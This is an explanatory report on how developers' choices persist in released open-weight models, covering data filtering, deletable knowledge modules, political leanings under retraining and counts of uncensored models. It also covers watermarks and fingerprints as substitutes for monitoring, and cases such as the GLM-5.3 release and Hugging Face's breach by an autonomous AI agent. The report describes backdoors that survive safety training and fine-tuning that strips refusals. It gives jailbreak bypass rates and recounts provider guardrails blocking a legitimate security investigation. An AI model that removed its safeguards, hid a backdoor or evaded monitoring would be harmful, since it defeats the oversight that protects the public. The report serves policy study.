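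O'Brien's team also tried to remove the subject altogether, while OpenAI left out half the papers. A model trained on the other half may still learn most of what the full set contains, because papers repeat each other. O'Brien's team compared models of identical design, but gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in other ways that affect their biology scores. OpenAI didn't test whether a fine-tuner could add the missing half back. Wallace and colleagues say that doing so might have made their attack stronger.

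Filtering training data to change a model's tendencies can backfire. Two other teams removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a model needs precise facts from a small set of documents to answer a question about a virus, but needs no such facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. Removing the worst examples therefore doesn't make it incapable of either.

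Moonshot's decision to cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data is hard to assess. The best evidence that filtering lasts comes from research on biology, but attacking and defending software require much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues treat filtering such closely connected abilities as an open question.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering produces one model with the same gaps for every user, so a vaccine laboratory that needs virology would have to wait for the developer to train a second model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), from AE Studio and Anthropic, tested an alternative that adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, and the shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time.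 The developer can later switch the module off or delete it.

The experiments measured what remained by comparing each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text on it as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a small trial on children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on a topic it kept and 0.61 on one it lost. Separate models that had never seen the lost topic scored 0.65 on it.

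A larger trial used a model with 800 million parameters and covered four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting modules removed knowledge of the subjects about as well as filtering did, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute needed for five separately filtered models. A small amount of retraining restored most of the knowledge removed by a rival method, which erases knowledge after the model has learned it. Modules also worked better than filtering when labelling was incomplete. When only half the training text had subject labels, scores on the subjects the model was meant to lose averaged 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering.

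The team repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the removal was more thorough in larger models, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. Nobody has shown that the separation survives the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as preliminary. The company hasn't used the method in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

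The experiments on withheld knowledge differ greatly in how hard the researchers tried to put it back.

| Experiment | Largest model | What the model missed | Later training on the missing subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Nearly all text flagged as related to biological weapons | About 305 million tokens | Filtering resisted far longer than later safeguards |
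| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | About half of several biology datasets | Extra biology training, but not on the withheld text | No clear effect from halving the data |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion parameters | The module for a subject | About 0.5 million tokens | Deletion about as durable as filtering |

The retraining budget in the last row is about 600 times smaller than in the first. Roland and colleagues expect a larger budget to recover part of the knowledge, as it would with filtering.

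Before an open-weight release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules. It would then lose the method's main advantage, because it could no longer switch on the virology module for a laboratory it trusts. It could still serve that laboratory through a hosted version.

### Values and political leanings

A model may favour one side on questions where people disagree. Some of these leanings are present in the base model, before the developer has trained it to answer users.

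Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such leanings in reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it is a derivative model too. The team had ten leading reward models score one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, and to many similar questions. Those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores than the Gemma group to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom".

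The team then trained its own pairs of reward models on identical sets of choices between two answers. With about 77,000 choices, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early and then levelled off, and closing it took roughly 100,000 or more. A gap between Alibaba's Qwen and the other two remained after 100,000. Another group's Llama and Gemma models differed strikingly even after 630,000, although that group's method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

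Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tried to remove a particular leaning, which nobody in those earlier experiments was trying to do. They used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently. They trained eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with the Democratic answers ranged from none to 99%, and then trained each version again on a new mixture of answers.

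The starting point hardly mattered in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Every version reached an even balance when between 40% and 60% of the new examples were Democratic. The starting point mattered more in preference training, where a model learns which of two answers is better. A balanced set of comparisons left the versions close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to reach an even balance. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning couldn't restore the balance from certain starting points with any mixture of examples.

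*Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning largely set a model's values and that later preference training changed them very little. Two fine-tuning datasets gave the same base model different values, although their makers mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions. The weak effect of preference training may help explain why the leanings in the reward models lasted so long, since reward models also learn from comparisons.

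A fine-tuner who knows about a leaning can therefore often change it, and one who doesn't may change it by accident. The evidence for a full reset is limited, though, because Liu and colleagues measured it on rephrased versions of questions covered in the new training. In their other tests, training moved answers less on questions it hadn't covered, so a fine-tuner might balance a model's answers on gun laws but leave a slant on a subject they overlooked. The researchers had also planted the leanings with a short round of fine-tuning, and leanings that a model absorbs throughout pretraining may be harder to change.

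Further training can also move a model back toward the character of its base model. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that, across 24 character traits in three models, fine-tuning for one trait tended to shift the others. In Qwen3.5-9B, these side effects correlated strongly (0.88) with the direction of its base model. One explanation is that almost any fine-tuning weakens some of the character that the developer added last. If so, the personality a developer deliberately chose may be less durable than the tendencies its model picked up from the internet.

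Chinese models raise the same issue about politics. A company in China can filter its hosted service's answers on political topics, but the filter doesn't come with the weights. Any slant that remains when someone runs the weights abroad must come from the model itself or from the new host's instructions. CAISI could have separated these two sources when it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but its assessment covers capability, security and refusals, not political slant. A fine-tuner could change any slant in the weights with the kind of retraining Liu's team used, at least on the questions the retraining covered.

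Political leanings can even pass to models that contain none of the developer's weights. Liu and colleagues had their partisan versions of Llama answer 5,000 questions from ordinary tasks, including school mathematics, and then trained smaller models on the answers. For every task and every smaller model, the models trained on answers from opposing versions differed politically in the same direction as those versions. A company that uses a downloaded model to produce training data could therefore pass on the model's leanings without including any political questions.

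### Hidden behaviour

A holder is unlikely to train away a behaviour that it doesn't know about. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) lists hidden behaviour among the things fine-tuned models inherit, along with knowledge, vocabulary and licence terms. Câmara founded a company that develops its own language models, so he has an interest in stressing the drawbacks of building on someone else's. For this point he relies on a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which behaviour that researchers had deliberately implanted survived safety training. The experiment shows that hidden behaviour can persist, but not how often released models contain it.

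Ordinary tests can also miss differences that matter later. Liu and colleagues compared models that gave a similar balance of Democratic and Republican answers but had reached it through different training. They then trained each model further on answers from the side it favoured less. Among models that had gone through three stages of training, those that had started out Republican switched 84% of the answers in question, compared with 26% for those that had started out Democratic. A buyer who tested only the current answers would have rated these models as equally neutral.

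Finding a hidden behaviour in a derivative model doesn't prove that the original developer put it there. Casper and colleagues point out that any party in a long chain of modifications could insert a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Fine-tuners can also create bad behaviour unintentionally, as happened in the experiment on insecure code.

### What a failed attempt to undo a safeguard proves

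Researchers who remove a safeguard show that it can be done with their resources, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the safeguard would survive a stronger one. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them burdensome.

A test result therefore means little without a description of the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers often leave this description vague or omit it. He proposes that they state in advance the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

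OpenAI was unusually explicit about the first few when it tested gpt-oss. Time is harder to specify for an open-weight model, because the copies remain available while computing gets cheaper and others publish better methods. An attack that failed in 2025 may succeed on the same weights in 2027.

Model size is another reason for caution. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were far weaker than the leading open models, and the team didn't train them to act as chatbots. The trend in Roland's experiments suggests that withholding knowledge works better in larger models, but Casper and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each document and so need more thorough filtering. Only tests on large models can settle this, and few groups outside the developer firms can afford to train one from scratch.

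### When a lasting choice is a mistake

A choice that survives in other people's copies of a model lets the developer influence those copies but not control them. If the firm later changes its mind, the same durability makes the choice hard to undo.

Tse and colleagues, whose framework is a joint project of Concordia AI and Z.ai, describe how a fault can spread when many applications are built on a few open base models, since the applications share any bias or weakness in those models. Z.ai, which publishes such models, would have to rely on downstream developers to install its corrections.

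Durability also affects how easily holders can repair a developer's mistake. A skilled holder can train away an unnecessary refusal, but missing knowledge is a bigger problem. Suppose a regulator persuades a firm to filter virology out of a model, and a vaccine laboratory then finds that its downloaded copy is useless for its work. The laboratory can try to add the knowledge using its own papers, computing and experts, which are much the same resources an attacker would need.

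## Field data on who runs, changes and redistributes released models

Experiments show what holders can do to a released model, but most of the evidence on how many do it comes from Hugging Face, where uploaders often name the model theirs came from and download counts are public. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) described the site as a possible "chokepoint" for AI policy. The site held just over 300,000 models then and about two million two years later.

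The records show much more concentration than there would be if each of those models had its own holder who set its behaviour independently. In that case, no other company could take over the developer firm's role. However, the records don't cover what happens after a model is downloaded.

### Family trees

For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models and linked each derivative to the parent its uploader had declared. A derivative could be a fine-tune, a merger of several models, an adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies a model) or a quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that they fit on cheaper hardware. One family starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivatives over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct descendants, made up of 13 quantisations and five fine-tunes,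 and only two of the fine-tunes have descendants of their own.

People usually quantise a model to make it easier to run, not to change its behaviour. Someone with a quantised copy of Granite still gets more or less the defaults that IBM trained into it.

Fine-tuners also tend to make similar changes. Laufer and colleagues compared the tags on models' pages, which record things like language, task and licence. Two fine-tunes of the same parent had tags more like each other's than like the parent's. This suggests that people who work separately often want the same things from a model, though it doesn't show that the models behave alike.

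*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. Downloads were even more concentrated, with 249 of 714,018 models accounting for 80%. The choices a few dozen developers make before release therefore affect the starting point of most fine-tunes.

### Whose models people download

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

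Among models less than a year old in August 2025, those from Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads and those from American ones 15.8%. Users with no declared organisation had 33.8%, and international or online groups had 23.8%. The most downloaded account, with 16.4%, belonged to a community group that repackages other developers' models. DeepSeek came second with 9.6%. Three repackaging groups together had over 22%.

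*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models from well-known developers and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026. Chinese models had 1.15 billion of these, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million downloads, and in February 2026 it was the starting point for 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations.

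The results differ partly because the two teams credit downloads to different people. When someone downloads a repackaged Qwen model, Longpre and colleagues credit the repackager, while Lambert and Brand leave most community copies out. Longpre and colleagues also include image and speech models. Lambert and Brand's figures are a better guide to who trained the language models people use, but the two campaign for more American open models and so have a reason to stress China's lead.

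### Downloads and use

Both teams count downloads, which measure use only indirectly. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download. An automated test that fetches a model every hour would add 24 downloads a day to their total and one to Longpre's. A hospital that fetches the model once and runs it for 5,000 staff would add one to each total. By late May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, about six times as many as any other model of similar size, but that doesn't mean 37.8 million people had a copy.

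OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to companies that host models, counts the tokens that models process, which provides a check on download figures. Meta's Llama models had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten for open models by August 2025, but the family was still second in total downloads in March 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% of the top ten's tokens by January, with no comparable rise in downloads.

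OpenRouter's data have their own bias. Longpre and colleagues decided against using them because the service has a limited range of users and models, and attracts people to models they can't reach through another service. The data leave out people who use DeepSeek's own app or run a model at home.

### How much use is of unmodified copies

No study has measured what share of use is of copies that nobody has changed, but two sets of figures give a rough idea.

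Longpre's team had annotators examine 2,875 of the most popular models, which made up about half of all downloads. Supervised fine-tunes of other models accounted for 21% of downloads, models made by continued pretraining for 16%, and quantised models for 4%. At most 59% of downloads were therefore of models that didn't derive from another. But a company usually makes its chatbot from its own base model, so many of the derivatives contain the defaults their developer meant to release. The share of downloads with those defaults intact could be well above 59%, though some holders will have changed their copies privately after downloading them.

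Other popular models reflect the choices of two firms. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training one of Alibaba's models on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, and the new model had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026. A holder who runs it unchanged gets DeepSeek's defaults and whatever remains of Alibaba's.

The second set of figures covers hosted use. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter. The ten most popular makers of open models accounted for 33.8 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025. Nine of them train their own base models. The tenth, the German company TNG, builds on DeepSeek's weights and accounted for 1.13 trillion tokens, or about 3% of that total. The list leaves out smaller fine-tuners, but it suggests that people who use open models through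 hosts mostly choose what the original developers released. A host can still add its own system prompt or filter.

### Models made to drop safeguards

Some holders who remove a model's refusals publish the altered model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a search of Hugging Face for models deliberately altered to stop refusing. Keywords in English, Chinese and Japanese produced 17,727 candidates, which a language model sorted. Among those published between January 2024 and early March 2026, the language model identified 3,471 original models without safeguards and 8,164 compressed copies of them. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

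*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports a higher figure of 11,598 out of more than 700,000 language models, or under 2%. The two searches covered different periods and used different methods, so comparing their results can't establish a trend. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the 11,598 models as unsuitable for some audiences.

A small share of models can still attract many users. These models averaged 15,461 downloads each, for a total of about 179 million. The most popular ones raise that average a great deal, since even the tenth on the list had more than 2.5 million. "Uncensored" models also vary in how far they have lost their safeguards. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

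Many people remove safeguards from released models, but a few accounts make most of the compressed copies. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original model with its safeguards removed, and 61% of them had published just one. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs reports that downstream copies remain available. If Hugging Face had removed all three at once, about half the compressed copies would have gone, but anyone could have made new ones from the remaining originals.

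Accounts published about 89 original models of this kind a month until late 2025. New software then automated most of the work, and afterwards accounts published about 338 a month.

These counts are a poor measure of harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models, and classified 25% as openly malicious, such as those for hacking or fraud. The rest could have legitimate uses. Searches limited to language models also miss some of the worst cases. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

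### Licence terms along the chain

Downstream users are unlikely to follow a developer's conditions, such as a ban on surveillance, if they never see them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application on GitHub. They linked datasets to models using model makers' own declarations, and linked models to applications by searching GitHub for each model's name and analysing the code to confirm that the program loads the model. They then compared the licences at each step.

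Permissive licences, which impose few conditions, were usually kept. Licences designed for AI, which often forbid particular uses, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 sampled applications that used it and declared a licence had dropped StarCoder's terms.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that 35.5% of steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. A related study by the same research group, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined whether people meet even the light conditions of permissive licences, which require anyone who passes on the work to include the licence text and copyright notice. It found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the licence text.

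| Step | Terms | Share that kept them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to derivative model | Any licence | 85% | Laufer and colleagues, 2025 |
| Model to application | Any type of licence | 86.4% | Jewitt and colleagues, July 2026 |
| Model to application | AI-specific licence | 4.2% | Jewitt and colleagues, July 2026 |
| Model to application | AI-specific licence | 0.4% | Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 |
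| Model to application | Copyright notice of a permissively licensed model | 5.75% | Jewitt and colleagues, February 2026 |

The two high figures come mostly from permissive licences, which have few conditions that a derivative could drop. Laufer and colleagues found that when a derivative's licence differed from its parent's, it was usually more permissive. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, yet when a derivative had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT.

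The 2025 study covered popular models in general, while the July 2026 study covered only models whose makers declare their training data, about 7% of the models on Hugging Face. Because the studies covered different groups, the rise from 0.4% to 4.2% isn't evidence that people have become more careful.

A missing licence label doesn't always mean that someone has broken the terms. A programmer can publish their own code under an MIT licence and have it download the model from Hugging Face, where the original licence still appears. But someone who builds on that code may never look there, so they are unlikely to learn of a ban on using the model for surveillance. Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need compliance to add a contract or a gated download, which makes users accept terms first. Gated models accounted for only about 3.6% of downloads in Longpre's data.

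Conditions meant for everyone get lost, but Moonshot's commercial terms for Kimi K3 depend less on labels because they target a few large cloud companies.

### Substitutes for the developer's monitoring

A developer that can't see the requests a copy receives has to work backwards from evidence of the copy's use, such as a piece of text or a report of harm.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in what a model writes. In one common method, the software that picks each word uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half, differently each time, and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. An ordinary 200-word passage would contain about 100 of them by chance, and fewer than one in ten million would contain at least 140. In a 20-word message, the same proportion is 14 favoured words, and about 6% of ordinary messages would contain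 at least that many, so the method works poorly on short texts.

A host can watermark everything it serves. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run the weights themselves can leave out the watermarking software, and can fine-tune or edit the model to remove a watermark trained into its weights. Even an intact watermark identifies only the model, or perhaps the host, not the person who asked for the text.

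Fingerprints link a derivative model to its source. If both sets of weights are public, researchers can compare them directly, because ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. This could reveal parent models that uploaders didn't declare, which Laufer's family trees miss. Outsiders can't compare weights when the suspected derivative runs behind someone else's service, but a developer can plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret question, then later ask the service that question.

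A planted fingerprint is a harmless backdoor, and heavy retraining or a filter on the service's answers may defeat it. Comparing weights also fails if someone has trained a model from scratch on the original's outputs. When a fingerprint works, it can help a developer show that a cloud company owes royalties.

Researchers can also scan public repositories, as 10a Labs did. Its search depended heavily on the words uploaders use in names and descriptions, so it probably missed people who removed safeguards without saying so. It didn't cover Chinese sites such as ModelScope, and GitHub's search tool returns at most 1,000 results per query. Hugging Face could be more thorough because it has the files and could test how the models answer. Asking each of two million models 100 questions would produce 200 million answers, so Hugging Face would have to start with the popular models. That would cover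 most downloads but could easily miss a specialised tool that a few criminals use.

Incident reports start from a harm. For example, a bank that receives forged emails describes them in a shared database, and investigators look for similar cases. Of these methods, only incident reports can detect the effects of a copy that someone runs privately and never publishes. But the bank may not know whether a model wrote the emails, let alone which model or whose copy. Honest users can report faults more precisely because they know what they are running and want the faults fixed. Incident reports are therefore likely to give the developer better information about accidents than about deliberate misuse.

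With any of these methods, a developer that discovers a problem still has to ask someone else to act, either the host of a copy or the site that lists a published derivative.

### Which users still have a common agent

Hardware limits push people who want to run the largest models towards hosts. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary home computer can load. At the same precision, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. Many of the models without safeguards are small too. Of the repositories that 10a Labs found, 41% hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

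When people reach a large open model through a host, the host can take over as common agent. This group is sizeable, since open-weight models accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. It is harder to say how concentrated the hosts are, because Aubakirova and colleagues report tokens by model developer. Their figures don't show whether two or three hosts serve most of the customers or dozens share them.

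If one host refuses a request, the customer can often take it to another host that offers the same model. OpenRouter works with more than 60 providers, and at least ten companies offered Kimi K3 in August 2026. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to it. If a regulator persuaded every other host to tighten its rules, that company would probably gain customers.

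OpenRouter could itself act as a common agent, because it can drop a model or a provider for all its customers at once. But it knows little about what those customers are doing, since it sorts only about 0.25% of prompts by topic, and only for customers who have agreed to share their prompts.

The sites that distribute weights have narrower influence. Of the applications that 10a Labs found using models without safeguards, 43% mention a single registry that makes models easy to run locally, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. If that registry stopped listing such models, many of these applications would be harder to set up.

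Host companies therefore restore a common agent mainly for ordinary customers of large models. A business that uses Kimi K3 for its help desk has little reason to switch hosts over a refusal to write malware, so a regulator can use the host to influence what the business gets. The regulator has much less influence over someone who runs a small model at home, and least over people determined to avoid refusals, because they can choose a lenient host or download an already altered model. As small models improve, more of the work that now needs a host will probably move to private computers.

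## Case reports of developers acting before and after release

In the summer of 2026, a developer's model turned out to be better at hacking than the developer expected, and a government ordered a developer to cut off users. The companies involved published dated accounts, which show how developers respond to such events, while download records show only which models people take. A single case can prove that a firm was able to do something or that a safeguard failed. It can't show how often such things happen, and it rarely shows what would have happened if the firm had chosen differently. Reporters also pick out unusual events, so these cases are a poor guide to an ordinary release.

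### Two weeks before the weights

On Friday 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, its new flagship model for programming, but did not publish the weights. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the weights would follow in about two weeks, once Z.ai had finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Until then Z.ai would decide who could use the model, starting with a group of launch partners. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner was not a detached observer, because Concordia had written a risk framework with Z.ai.

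The delay was over concerns about hacking. Z.ai published scores for finding flaws in software and for turning them into working attacks. It compared GLM-5.3 with its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and with Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 that has no cybersecurity safeguards and that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws and confirming that they are real | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
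| ExploitBench: exploiting flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model on Hugging Face, calls the model's hacking ability an emergent capability that developed faster than the company expected. It can't have been a complete surprise, because Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai hadn't intended the model's skill at exploiting flaws to rise so much.

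For those two weeks, Z.ai had the same powers over GLM-5.3 as any firm has over a hosted model. It could choose the users, retrain the model or decide not to publish it. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua University, Nankai University and several Chinese security companies among those who tested the model with Z.ai. The tests found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects whose maintainers wanted help. It sold access to the model before releasing the weights, through subscriptions starting at $18 a month.

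The partners and maintainers gained a head start on attackers, and people waiting for the weights lost only two weeks. Outside authorities had little time to form a view. CAISI, the US government's testing body, took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 after its release. If it had gained access to GLM-5.3 on the day of the announcement and worked at the same pace, it would have finished on 5 September, about a week after the planned release.

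Z.ai had also announced when its partners' head start would end. Anthropic had set no end date when it restricted an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to trusted defenders in April 2026. Those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and their advantage would last until somebody else built a comparable model. Z.ai's partners would lose theirs as soon as Z.ai published the weights.

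While still delaying the flagship's weights, Z.ai released those of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, under the permissive MIT licence. OpenRouter customers had already been trying Flash under the name Ox Alpha. How much releasing Flash first weakened the precaution depends on how much of the flagship's hacking skill it shares.

Z.ai said it would protect GLM-5.3 against misuse by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the weights. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but a developer can enforce that restriction only on customers of a hosted service. Anyone who downloads the weights has those functions too, subject to whatever refusals Z.ai trained into the model. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it couldn't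 control how people modified or used the published model.

By early September the weights were on Hugging Face, with 410,074 downloads in the previous month. Users had declared three fine-tunes and 37 quantised versions. As with IBM's Granite, most people who published a derivative wanted to make the model cheaper to run rather than change its behaviour.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Critics began to object before Z.ai released the weights. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai could still have acted on his warning, but the most detailed criticism came after the release, when it was too late to act.

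CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests. Simulated attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.ai's lax safeguards significantly increased the hacking capability available to criminals, though they accepted that defenders can use the model too.

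Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a hosted model has defences that a download can't have. The bypass rates also matter less than they seem to because further training easily removes refusals. Stricter refusals would have slowed people who only write prompts but done little to stop a capable fine-tuner. The more important choices were how much hacking skill to train into the model and whether to publish it.

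A month later, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best performance Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, although it was still behind the leading models. Counting a single success is generous because an attacker may need a model that succeeds reliably, though an attacker who can easily retry may not.

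In a joint American and British test in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on a target, the most severe outcome, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. This gives some support to the view that the alarm was excessive, but it is weak evidence about the newer GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, against Kimi K3's 32.2%.

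In August, Z.ai had argued for release, saying that small security teams and open-source maintainers should have advanced defensive tools and that a few closed providers shouldn't control those tools. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues more broadly in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power.

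These tests all measured what the model can do in a laboratory. None counted attacks that would not have happened without it or flaws that defenders fixed because they had it, so the dispute can't settle whether Z.ai was right to publish. A convincing report on 20 August could still have kept the weights private, but Anthropic's report on 29 September could influence only Z.ai's hosted service, its next release, or other people's decisions about what to run.

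### One order and every customer

Two months earlier, a different developer had to act on the orders of a single principal, the US government, when Anthropic received an export control directive on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, adds that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for all customers worldwide but kept its other models available.

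The government's order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no quick way to separate them from Americans, so it cut off both groups. The customers lost access that evening without a chance to object, and Anthropic lost their business.

Anthropic disagreed but complied. It understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws in the demonstration Anthropic saw were minor and already known, and other public models could also find them. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

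Anthropic, the company that lost, wrote this account on the day, but it had no reason to exaggerate how completely it obeyed. The account therefore still establishes that an authority that never touched the weights was able to withdraw a model Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The shutdown may not have made anyone safer, because if other models had the same ability, as Anthropic maintained, a person with bad intentions could have used one of them.

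On 12 June, the directive worked more like the veto that Bernheim and Whinston allow each principal than like the bidding in common agency theory, because no customer could have offered Anthropic enough to make it defy the order. A firm can therefore be a common agent for months and still act for a single principal for one evening.

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 before the directive arrived, the government could still have closed Anthropic's own service and pressed American hosts to do the same. Copies abroad, which foreign nationals would have been most likely to use, would have kept working, so the order would have mainly affected the users the government was least concerned about.

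Hosting also made the decision reversible. By August Anthropic was again offering Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. A government can order a firm to switch off a hosted model and later let the firm switch it back on.

Using such power may weaken it. *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, by the privacy-technology nonprofit OpenMined, describes a framework for nominally voluntary review of frontier models before release, created by executive order in June 2026. Within weeks the government had used it to delay models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper cites reporting that this pressure is pushing some developers towards open weights, because nobody can pressure a provider into switching them off. That evidence is second-hand, but the incentive is easy to understand after 12 June, because the next directive won't reach customers who have moved to downloaded models.

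### A holder with no firm in between

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered an intruder in its systems, an autonomous AI agent system that carried out many thousands of separate actions. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes how someone had uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. The intruder then stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend.

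To work out what the attacker had done, the security team wanted a language model to read a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the guardrails couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out.

The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected. Neither the attacker data nor the stolen credentials in the log left the company's systems.

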